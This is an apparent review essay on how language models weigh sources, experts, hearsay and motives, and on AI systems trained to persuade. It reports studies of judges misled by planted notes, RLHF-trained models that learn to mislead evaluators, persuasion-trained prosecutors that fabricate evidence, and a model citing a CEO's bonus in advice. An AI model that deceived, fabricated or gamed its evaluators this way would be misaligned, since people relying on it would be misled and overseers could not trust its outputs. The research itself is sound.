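Inaccurate ratings are only part of the problem. The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with measured reliability, and their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their ratings. We would therefore expect the updates to have a correlation of about 0.46 × 0.41, or 0.19, with measured reliability. The observed correlation is half that. The multiplication is rough, partly because the 0.41 compares sites and the other correlations compare trials. A model might rate the same site differently from one trial to the next, and that variation would affect its updates without making them more accurate.

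Another reason to be careful with the 0.46 is that the model rated the site after seeing the claim. An implausible claim is a good reason to think less of its source, as in Hahn and colleagues' model, so ratings and updates might go together partly because both depend on how plausible the claim looked. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that 0.46 is far below the maximum of 1, but even an ideal judge would not reach 1, because the right update also depends on how sure the judge was to begin with and how far the claim is from the judge's initial view.

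One prompt asked the models to check first whether their original answer had been correct, and they kept more correct answers. Asking them to reason step by step improved two of the truth-related measures. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but it also made the models update too much, so they abandoned more correct answers. Telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed what the site said made no detectable difference to source discernment.

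### Endorsements from experts

Language models' answers change much more when a source is called an expert than when it is identified as a particular news site. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. They added a line stating that one, three, five or nine friends or domain experts had all given a certain answer. In other runs, the answers supposedly came from other language models. The stated answer was right half the time, regardless of its supposed source.

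The models repeated a wrong answer to a reading question 36.5% of the time when it came from nine experts and 16% of the time when it came from nine other language models. On their own, they got about 11% of these questions wrong, so the experts added roughly 25 percentage points of error and the other models about 5. On the reasoning questions, the rates were 39% with experts and 15.5% with other language models, and on the moral questions they were 64% and 39%. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

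Bajaj and Tiganj call the added answers uninformative, and over the whole experiment they were. But the researchers didn't tell the models this, so the greater influence of experts doesn't by itself show a bias, as with Ye and colleagues' invented citations. Whether it was a bias depends on whether the models gave the experts' answers more weight than was justified.

We can estimate the weight that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave to each group. Bajaj and Tiganj recorded how far a wrong answer from nine people shifted the model's log-odds on the reading questions. Raising $e$ to the power of that shift gives the likelihood ratio that the model in effect applied. If we assume that the nine answered independently, the ninth root of that ratio gives the model's implied odds that each person was right.

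| Who gave the answer | Shift in log-odds | Likelihood ratio for all nine | Implied accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.97 | about 2,900 | 71% |
| Other language models | 3.70 | about 40 | 60% |
| Friends | 2.31 | about 10 | 56% |

Since 71% is a modest estimate of an expert's accuracy on a reading question, a ratio of 2,900 gives little sign of excessive trust, although the calculation is imperfect. Experts' errors are rarely independent, and a model's raw probabilities are often too extreme to treat as its degrees of belief. There is better evidence of bias in the fact that the models could have checked the experts' answers, because the prompt included the passage needed for each question. This isn't conclusive either, since the models misread about one passage in nine even without experts to mislead them.

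Bajaj and Tiganj also staged disagreements between one person and one language model. Models changed only 4% to 13% of their original answers. Depending on the type of question, 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the person's answer when the person was an expert, but only 28% to 40% when the person was a friend.

Mammen and colleagues compared correct endorsements with wrong ones at each level of expertise. A version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of a set of medical questions correctly on its own.

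| Who endorsed an option | Change in accuracy if the option was right | Change in accuracy if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

As with the expert hints in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, we can work out how often an endorser must be right for the endorsement to help. The physician's endorsement helps this model if she is right more than 48% of the time, and the resident's helps if he is right more than 45% of the time. Real physicians may well do better than that. If so, deferring to them is a good policy by the accuracy standard.

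The model's response to students is harder to defend as rational. It became less accurate when a student endorsed the right answer, so the endorsement can't help no matter how often the student is right. Moving away from an option because a student chose it would make sense only if students did worse than random guessing. The drop could also have nothing to do with the student, because adding any line to a prompt can change a model's answers.

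Mammen and colleagues conclude that models built for step-by-step reasoning remain susceptible to influence from experts. This is less striking because they took each answer from the probabilities the models assigned to the options, without letting the models write out any reasoning first. Deferring to an expert is more reasonable when a model hasn't had a chance to work through the problem.

The source can also affect how much confidence a model expresses. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence on science questions from either a highly reputable source or an anonymous one. The models expressed more confidence with the reputable source but were not always more accurate. All the evidence supported the right answer, so even a model that used it regardless of source would have done well.

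### "You learned" and "someone said"

Sometimes a listener knows only that a claim is second-hand. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much difference that makes to models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In a separate run, the model also received a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In an invented example, the scene is a man running down a street, the statement is that he is exercising, and the new sentence is that he is wearing a suit.

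Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. All of them moved their estimates in the right direction when they had "learned" the sentence, by 16 to 29 points on average, and 13 of them moved 2 to 9 points less when "someone said" it. The table gives the average change in the estimate for five of the configurations.

| Model | Learned, supporting sentence | Learned, opposing sentence | Someone said, supporting sentence | Someone said, opposing sentence |
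|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | +15.9 | −21.3 | +15.0 | −18.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | +27.9 | −28.7 | +24.9 | −23.5 |

Averaged over both kinds of sentence, Claude's and Gemini's estimates moved about 86% as far on hearsay as on learned facts, and GPT-6.1 Sol's moved about 79% as far. A listener would respond much like Claude and Gemini if they thought an unnamed speaker had an 86% chance of being right and would otherwise keep their original estimate. An 86% chance seems reasonable for a stranger who mentions what a runner is wearing. Jhang makes no claim about how far the estimates should move, because the people who labelled the sentences recorded only the direction.

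Second-hand support had almost no effect on OLMo, while second-hand objections had their full effect. This doesn't look like a discount for an uncertain source, because doubt about the speaker should shrink both effects alike. GPT-6.1 Sol instead discounted objections more than support.

Jhang also found that hearsay moved the estimate in the wrong direction more often than learned facts did. This happened in 11.7% of cases with hearsay and 9.2% with learned facts for GPT-6.1 Sol, and in 22.1% and 16.3% for OLMo. Jhang concludes that hearsay does more than shrink the movement. Doubting that a speaker is well informed should never reverse an update, although expecting the speaker to lie could. But chance may account for some of the reversals, because each model gave its two estimates in separate runs, and random variation between runs more easily reverses a smaller true movement.

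### Choosing between two track records

The experiments with experts leave the models to guess how reliable each source is. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) instead showed eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One source had been right nine times out of ten and the other five. The model then had to bet $100 on which would do better next time. The human had the better record in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half.

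The models should bet on the predictor with the better record. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, the predictor with nine correct predictions is about 97% likely to be the better one. But when predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. Even if they chose it every time it was better, they must also have chosen it in about 40% of the trials where the human was better. They bet on the algorithm at almost the same rate when predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes, and favored it least when diagnosing heart disease.

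Bo and colleagues also asked the same models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, without showing them any track record. Every model gave humans the higher average, by 5 to 31 points. Many of the bets still went to the algorithm, even though both the models' stated trust and the track record favoured the strong human.

This is better evidence of bias than the experiments with randomly assigned labels, because the models had information that should have overridden any general belief about humans or algorithms. It agrees with Guo and colleagues' result that two small models moved towards a source the prompt described as never right. But the models Bo and colleagues tested here date from 2024 or earlier, and the smaller ones were more likely to bet on the weaker algorithm.

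### Labels that judges don't mention

If models don't weigh sources well, their explanations might reveal the problem. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. Some texts were answers to factual questions and others were creative writing. The researchers labelled the texts, for example saying that a human expert had written the first and an unknown source the second, and then swapped the labels.

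GPT-4o was 18 points more likely to choose a factual answer when that answer was labeled "expert" and its rival came from an unknown source. A "human" label raised the likelihood by 7 points against an unknown source. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned either label. Across all six models, at most 2% of explanations mentioned whether a human or a language model had supposedly written the text, even where swapping those labels changed the verdicts by 45 points.

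The labels were false, but as in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, nobody told the judges so. Knowing that an expert wrote a factual answer could be useful, because the judge may be unable to check every statement, whereas nearly everything it needs to judge a story is on the page. A judge using labels as evidence about what it can't check should therefore rely on them more for factual answers. But the average effect across all the kinds of label tested was larger for creative writing, at about 23 points, compared with 18 for factual answers.

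That pattern suggests bias, but it may also occur because two stories are often so close in quality that a small influence can reverse the decision. Comparing how much the labels changed each judge's stated confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

Some judges' explanations did mention certain labels. When the labels described the authors as "educated" or "uneducated", 76% of Qwen3 235B's explanations of factual verdicts mentioned this. For creative writing, only 13% did, although the same labels moved the model's verdicts there by 74 points.

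A model can mention a source label in its explanation without being influenced by it. On the factual questions, Qwen3 referred to the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 25%, but swapping those labels moved Qwen3's verdicts by 3 points and Gemma's not at all. To find out whether a label influenced a verdict, we have to change the label and run the model again.

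## Whether language models discount motives and unsupported certainty

The labels in the previous experiments identified the speaker but not what the speaker stood to gain. Oktar and colleagues found that people discount advice when they know the adviser earns a bonus from it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether language models do the same in a simple game, in Oktar's scenarios and on real advertisements.

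### Advice and answers seen by accident

People who want to mislead others can choose what they say, but not what others see without their knowledge. Wu and colleagues tested whether models act on this difference. In their game, two players look at 20 pictures and subtract the number of yellow circles from the number of blue ones. The first player gets clearer pictures. The second player guesses, sees either the first player's advice, which may be dishonest, or the first player's actual answer, and can then revise the guess. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played against themselves.

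Both models moved further toward an answer they had spied than toward advice, and further when the players shared a prize than when they competed for it. People do the same, although they moved only slightly further toward spied answers (37% of the way) than toward advice (34%).

Asking the models to reason step by step made them easier to sway. They then moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number in three of the four combinations of model and type of information. Some of this shift was probably reasonable, because GPT-4o's first guesses were right less than a fifth of the time and it had been told that the other player had a clearer picture. But at least one of the three combinations involved advice, and moving that far is harder to defend when the other player may be lying.

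### Recommendations from people with a stated payment

Wu and colleagues then gave ten language models Oktar's credit card, house and medicine scenarios, each with four speakers and four levels of payment. The language models rated the same things people had, from 0 to 100. Wu and colleagues put the ratings of motives into Oktar's model to calculate how much a rational listener would trust each recommendation.

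| Models | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| o1 and o3-mini (trained to reason at length) | 0.71 to 0.72 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (trained to reason at length) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Three small open-weight models | 0.29 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.70 |

The large models without built-in reasoning ranked the speakers sensibly. The reasoning models did worse, mostly when they were advising a user who had received the recommendation. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when it was the listener and −0.14 when it was advising a user. This is limited evidence, since Wu and colleagues ran each reasoning model only ten times per condition, but the result matters because chatbots are more often used to advise someone than to be the listener.

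These correlations may overstate the models' vigilance because they measure whether trust rises and falls in the right places, but not whether it moves far enough. A listener who lowers their trust by one point wherever the rational model lowers it by ten still has a perfect correlation. Each model also rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, with nothing else changing between questions, which made it hard to miss that the payment mattered. And because the rational model used each language model's own ratings, a good fit shows that the language model's judgments are consistent with one another, not that its opinions of strangers and doctors are accurate.

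### Sponsored passages from YouTube

In the last experiment, Wu and colleagues drew 300 sponsored passages at random from YouTube videos and removed the brand names so that models couldn't rely on prior information about the products. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the quality of each product, how good the deal was for the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

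The correlation with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the language model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, eight times by a statistically significant amount, but only to between 0.03 and 0.31. Even with the reminder, the language models' ratings usually fitted the rational model better for the shortest quarter of the passages than for the longest, as we would expect if other details in a long passage crowd out the motive.

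Part of the fall is reasonable because motives differ less among the YouTube speakers. In the credit card scenario, speakers ranged from an unpaid partner to a stranger with a $1,000 bonus, so a rational listener's trust should vary a great deal. Every YouTube channel in the sample is a stranger with a sponsor. In the earlier worked example, a listener who knows the stranger has a large bonus is 51% sure of the recommendation if the stranger's benevolence is 0.1 and 54% sure if it is 0.3. Differences in motive that should move trust by only three points can explain little of the variation in ratings, and a viewer would do better to think about the product. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the models may have used information about competence, which the rational model leaves out. Nobody measured how good the products were, so we can't tell whether the reminder made the ratings more accurate.

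Still, the reminder brought out an ability the models already had. Good evidence shows that large models rank speakers sensibly when someone states the motive. Weaker evidence, consistent across all three models, suggests that they fail to look for the motive when it is buried in realistic text.

A model can also notice a motive without discounting it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines models that advise companies in which an executive has a personal stake. In one trial, the CEO would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. The model reasoned that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and earn the CEO the bonus. Models in the study could openly cite such a bonus as a business reason for the decision, even though it was a conflict of interest. A check for whether a model mentions the incentive would wrongly pass such advice.

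Models do better when the offer itself looks suspicious. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), seven AI financial advisers gave strong warnings about fraudulent investments however the investor framed the question, and almost none about index funds and government bonds. They probably didn't need to infer anyone's motive, because fraudulent schemes often have features, such as guaranteed high returns, that many published warnings describe.

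### Advice that a model could have checked

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models resist bad advice on a task they can do themselves. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. One model played, and another model that had the correct solution advised it. The researchers instructed the adviser either to help the player or to make it fail. They told the player only that the advice might or might not be useful, except in one condition where they warned it that the adviser might be trying to mislead it.

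The table shows how many puzzles each player solved. All columns but the first were calculated backward from the paper's vigilance scores. The figures for helpful advice and for misleading advice without a warning agree with the paper's averages.

| Player | Alone | With helpful advice | With misleading advice | With misleading advice and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% |
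| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 98% | 24% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 96% | 26% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 86% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 58% | 16% | 18% |

Whether a player should take advice depends on how many of its advisers are helpful. Claude Sonnet 4 solves few puzzles alone, so it gains from taking advice if more than about 29% of its advisers are helpful. The threshold is 50% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Following advice was therefore reasonable for these three models if most advisers are helpful, as most probably are.

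Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, solved 98% of the puzzles alone. Helpful advice didn't improve its score, but misleading advice made it fail three-quarters of the puzzles, and more than half even after the warning. This is a bias, because it could have checked the advice itself. GPT-5 was just as good at the puzzles but mostly resisted the misleading advice, so being good at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will reject bad advice about it.

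Robinson and colleagues also counted the tokens (word fragments) each player generated, as a measure of effort. Players generally used fewer tokens than they did without an adviser when they followed misleading advice and failed a puzzle they could solve alone, and more when they resisted the advice. The drop in tokens resembles the way people bought less feedback on confident advisers. It doesn't prove that lower effort caused the failures, because a player that has already accepted someone else's plan has less to think about.

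In an October 2026 revision, Robinson and colleagues moved to three realistic agent tasks and six newer models. Malicious advice cut the share of tasks that the models completed by 40.6 percentage points. Yet when the researchers asked them to rate the advised actions, the models could tell the harmful ones from the helpful ones. As with the YouTube passages, the models could judge the advice but often didn't until someone asked. The average loss on the Sokoban puzzles was smaller, at 20 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 27B didn't get worse.

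### Verdicts that come without reasons

An adviser in Sokoban at least proposes moves that the player can examine, but the note that led judges with tools to reverse correct verdicts in *Grounded but Not Immune* gave no reasons. The researchers also varied the note to find out what made it effective.

In this part of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined failed attempts at a task and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each one contained. The planted note named every kind on the list. The researchers measured the share of previously unmarked kinds that the model marked when it saw the note, so 100% would mean that it accepted the whole claim.

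| What the researchers varied | Version of the note | Share of the remaining errors that the judge now marked |
|---|---|---|
| Form | States the errors as fact | 46% to 65% |
| | Only asks the judge to check for them | 22% to 24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | Nobody named | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Another language model | 38% |
| Certainty | Most certain wording | 62% |
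| | Two intermediate levels | 41% and 35% |
| | Most hedged wording | 22% |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler of the same length. An expert's name therefore has little effect on its own but strengthens a claim that comes with it. This matches the source-reliability model, where a source matters only through what it reports.

The order of the results also fits that model. Experts and confident statements moved the judge more than machines and hedged statements. An unattributed note had an effect (62%) close to the average for the four named sources (60%), as we would expect from a reader who doesn't know which of them wrote it. The size of the effect is harder to justify. A single attempt rarely contains every kind of error on a list, so the claim that one did was implausible and should have lowered the judge's opinion of its source. The judge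 could also look for each error itself.

We can estimate when this much deference improves accuracy, using the pass-or-fail verdicts from the main experiment. In that experiment, the note always contradicted the verdict the judge had reached without it. Claude Opus 4.7 reversed 38% of its correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 11% and 33%. Both judges reversed more often when they were wrong, so their own evidence still had some influence. If an expert's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, deferring at these rates improves accuracy when experts are right more than about 66% of the time for Opus and about 49% for Sonnet.

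Many human reviewers would pass that mark. The notes in the experiment were right only about a quarter of the time, because they always opposed a judge that was usually right. When the notes opposed only its correct verdicts, Opus's accuracy fell from 76% to 47%. So the judges' general willingness to defer may be reasonable, though not after a decisive check.

Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert. A judge that has inspected the results should give such a remark almost no weight.

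Telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also cut the helpful ones, in which the note corrected a mistake, from 30% to 12%. Sonnet became somewhat more selective, with the ratio of helpful to harmful reversals rising from 1.7 to 2.4, but it lost more than half of the corrections.

### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Giving reasons doesn't solve the problem if the judge doesn't check them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models an image, such as a medical scan or chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The researchers kept each answer the same and added a supporting explanation written by another model. The explanations were plain justifications,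 step-by-step reasoning, or arguments that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers that the judges rejected | Correct answers that the judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability hardly changed on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the change, and a model that always explains its answers would get higher marks even if its answers were no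 better.

Among people, being able to explain an answer is some evidence of having understood the question. Here it was almost no evidence, because the model that wrote the explanations could produce one for any answer. The judges didn't know this, but they could see the image. Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the explanations on 70 easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer correctly themselves. Persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 84% to 77%, which is a small effect but a clear mistake.

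The content of the explanations affected the judges' decisions. Generic text that could have accompanied any answer made them slightly less likely to accept an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much less likely to. They were better at detecting whether an explanation fitted the answer than whether it fitted the picture. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images.

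Instructing ten of the judges to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves before judging, made them reject wrong answers more often on average, but the gains varied widely. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5 8B.

Looking for manipulative language would help even less. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and the ratings did not correlate with how far the technique moved the judges. Threats and dense factual detail were at opposite ends of the rhetoric scale, but they reduced the rejection of wrong answers by about the same amount, 15 and 14 points. A judge that discounted only passages that sounded manipulative would still accept wrong answers that came with a calm, factual explanation.

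## Arguments from AI systems optimized to persuade

The explanations that misled the image judges came from a model that could write one for any answer. Developers can go further and train a model on data about which arguments succeed. An *optimized source* is a speaker, usually an AI system, whose arguments someone has shaped through training, prompting or selection to win approval or agreement. Readers learned from human writers how far to trust confident, expert-sounding prose. When an optimized source writes that prose, the cue's validity can fall, and so can the *base rate*, which is the share of claims that are right regardless of any cue. The reader's judging rule can also become exploitable.

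### How an optimized source differs from a human writer

Someone who writes like a pharmacologist has usually spent years learning pharmacology. A language model will write that way just as easily about a dangerous drug as a safe one. This lowers the cue validity of expert-sounding writing, as ChatGPT's release did for tailoring in job proposals, but it doesn't necessarily change the base rate.

Training on approval changes which errors a model makes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and that all 60 right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones look right to raters. Looking right then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an answer that looks right is right 75% of the time. Since raters reward whatever looks right, training turns each of the 20 plainly wrong answers into either a right answer or a wrong one that looks right. All 100 answers now look right, so the likelihood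 ratio drops to 1. The share of right answers stays at 60% if all 20 became convincing errors and rises to 80% if all 20 became right. Answers that look right are more reliable than before only if more than 15 of the 20 became right.

An optimized source may also have little reputation to lose. The pharmacologist who signed drug notes stayed honest because exposure would have cost her $500,000 in future work. Someone who runs a persuasive model under a new account name each week loses almost nothing when a reader catches an error. Such a person can exploit the rule "believe expert-sounding notes," and as more of these accounts appear, the cue's validity falls too. A company with a well-known assistant could lose customers, but only if they find out that the assistant was wrong.

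One system can also write for millions of people, so its readers' errors are correlated. If a million people each ask a different adviser who is right 80% of the time, about 200,000 of them get a wrong answer. If they all ask the same system, the whole million gets a wrong answer on one question in five. This doesn't change the cue's validity or the base rate for a single reader with a single answer, but it makes agreement between sources a weaker cue. As in the earlier example, two independent advisers who agree should take a reader from 50% to 94% if each is right 80% of the time. If there is a 50% chance that the second adviser is repeating the same chatbot as the first, the reader should only go to 86%. Correlated errors also give persuaders more reason to exploit a judging rule, because one argument that works can reach everyone.

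Finally, a speaker can optimize arguments against a fixed judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right arguments and 10% of wrong ones, so that acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 9. A speaker with a copy of the judge writes 12 drafts of each argument and submits one that passes. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, nearly every right conclusion gets through, and so do $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, of the wrong ones. The ratio falls to about 1.4, so a judge who started at 50% should be 58% sure after accepting an argument, not 90%. The judge is as careful as before, but the speaker can now exploit its errors. Giving less weight to tone, as Frankel and Kartik recommend for cues that are easy to game, would help only partly, because the drafts differ in content as well as tone.

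### Errors that win approval

Developers often train chatbots by asking people to rate answers, training a *reward model* to predict the ratings, and then adjusting the chatbot to score well on that model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to catch.

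Researchers trained a small model to answer two-option questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. They trained one version with a reward model built from ratings of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from the public's ratings of chatbots. They also trained a third model to write programs, and rewarded it when the programs passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, giving them three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, giving them ten minutes per program.

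| Task | Rise in share of outputs that evaluators approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
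| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

Approval rose, but the models hardly became more accurate. The last column is an upper limit calculated from the approval rates for wrong outputs, assuming that evaluators approved every correct one. The errors had become more convincing, and evaluators had not put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs after the model was trained (558 seconds against 540). The trained story model invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive, while the untrained one sometimes invented evidence unrelated to its answer.

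Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't settle the question. The reward model was given none of the story. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, and it rewarded arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the whole story, and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

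The replication repeated only the story task with the general reward model and didn't rerun the human evaluations. The programming task was also missing information, though the problem was milder, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut off. Wen's team replied that the missing information was deliberate, since human judges often lack information too.

Wen and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training. It is better evidence about training in which nobody can check the answers, where convincing errors became more common. The repeat with whole stories resembles the case in which most of the plainly wrong answers become right. Developers train chatbots both on questions whose answers can be checked and on questions whose answers can't, so a polished answer may be a better sign of correctness on arithmetic than on marriage advice.

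*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, with smaller increases in misleading language. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating for user satisfaction, up 48% from the untrained baseline. On political questions, weasel words increased by about 10%, empty rhetoric by 6%, and unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements) by about 4% each.

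### Training against a simulated listener

Training on ratings rewards persuasion only indirectly, but researchers can also reward it directly. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model argue for a claim to a second model, the listener, whose parameters stayed fixed. The first model was rewarded for how far the listener moved toward the claim, whether or not the claim was true. After training, a model with about three billion parameters persuaded the listener about as well as much larger models did. The improvement also carried over to listeners it hadn't trained against, so keeping a judge's parameters secret isn't enough to protect it.

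Cheng and You based their framework on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, in which the speaker chooses what to reveal but can't lie. It is hard to tell whether a trained model follows that rule when it argues about open questions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence for each case. A second model played a juror and stated its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor trained on 1,121 cases, and its reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could count the claims the prosecutor made up.

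Before training, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per case against a stubborn juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt. After 100 training steps, it fabricated more than six. With one model as prosecutor, the juror's probability rose by an average of 49 points before training and 86 after. With the other, it rose by 37 before and 86 after. After training, both models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't trained on.

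The 86-point rise took the juror's average belief in guilt from 10% to 96%. A juror who follows Bayes' rule could move that far on average only if 10% was far too low to begin with. If about one defendant in ten is guilty, and the juror knows how the prosecutor picks its arguments, the juror's beliefs must average 10% over many trials, however good the arguments are. The juror here came close to convicting everyone. It ran on the same model that later audited the arguments and counted the fabrications, so the model could spot them when given that task.

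In 8,800 simulated trials, logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were misrepresentation, pressure and false information. The reward neither favored nor penalized lying, so training could settle on whatever worked. Training also made the models worse at recognizing fabricated claims, even though the fabrications became easier for a model at any fixed stage of training to recognize. A source that can't recognize its own fabrications has no reason to sound less sure of them, so readers can't use its tone to spot them.

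Wei and colleagues reduced the problem. The best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty combined instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones. It made the small models about as persuasive and honest as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Training the models only to detect fabrications didn't reliably help.

Competition for an audience can have the same effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated markets, elections and social media, and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when they had told the models to stay truthful. Because the audiences were simulated, these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real election.

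### Paid persuaders and a model

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion using questions with checkable answers. Each of 888 quiz takers answered ten two-option questions for money, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was a paid person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

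| | Chose the persuader's answer when it was right | Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Talking to Claude therefore improves accuracy if Claude argues for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. The threshold for the human persuaders is 50%. An assistant that tries to help would easily exceed 55%, but one that argues for whatever its owner is selling may not.

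Being convinced can also be treated as a cue that an answer is right. Quiz takers accepted Claude's right answers 1.9 times as often as its wrong ones, and human persuaders' right answers 2.4 times as often as their wrong ones. If a persuader argues for the right answer half the time, an answer that the quiz taker accepts is 66% likely to be right when it comes from Claude and 71% likely when it comes from a person. Claude was more persuasive than people when it argued for right answers, but its advantage was three times as large when it argued for wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that quiz takers already accepted 85% of the human persuaders' right answers, which left little room for improvement. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did better than the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

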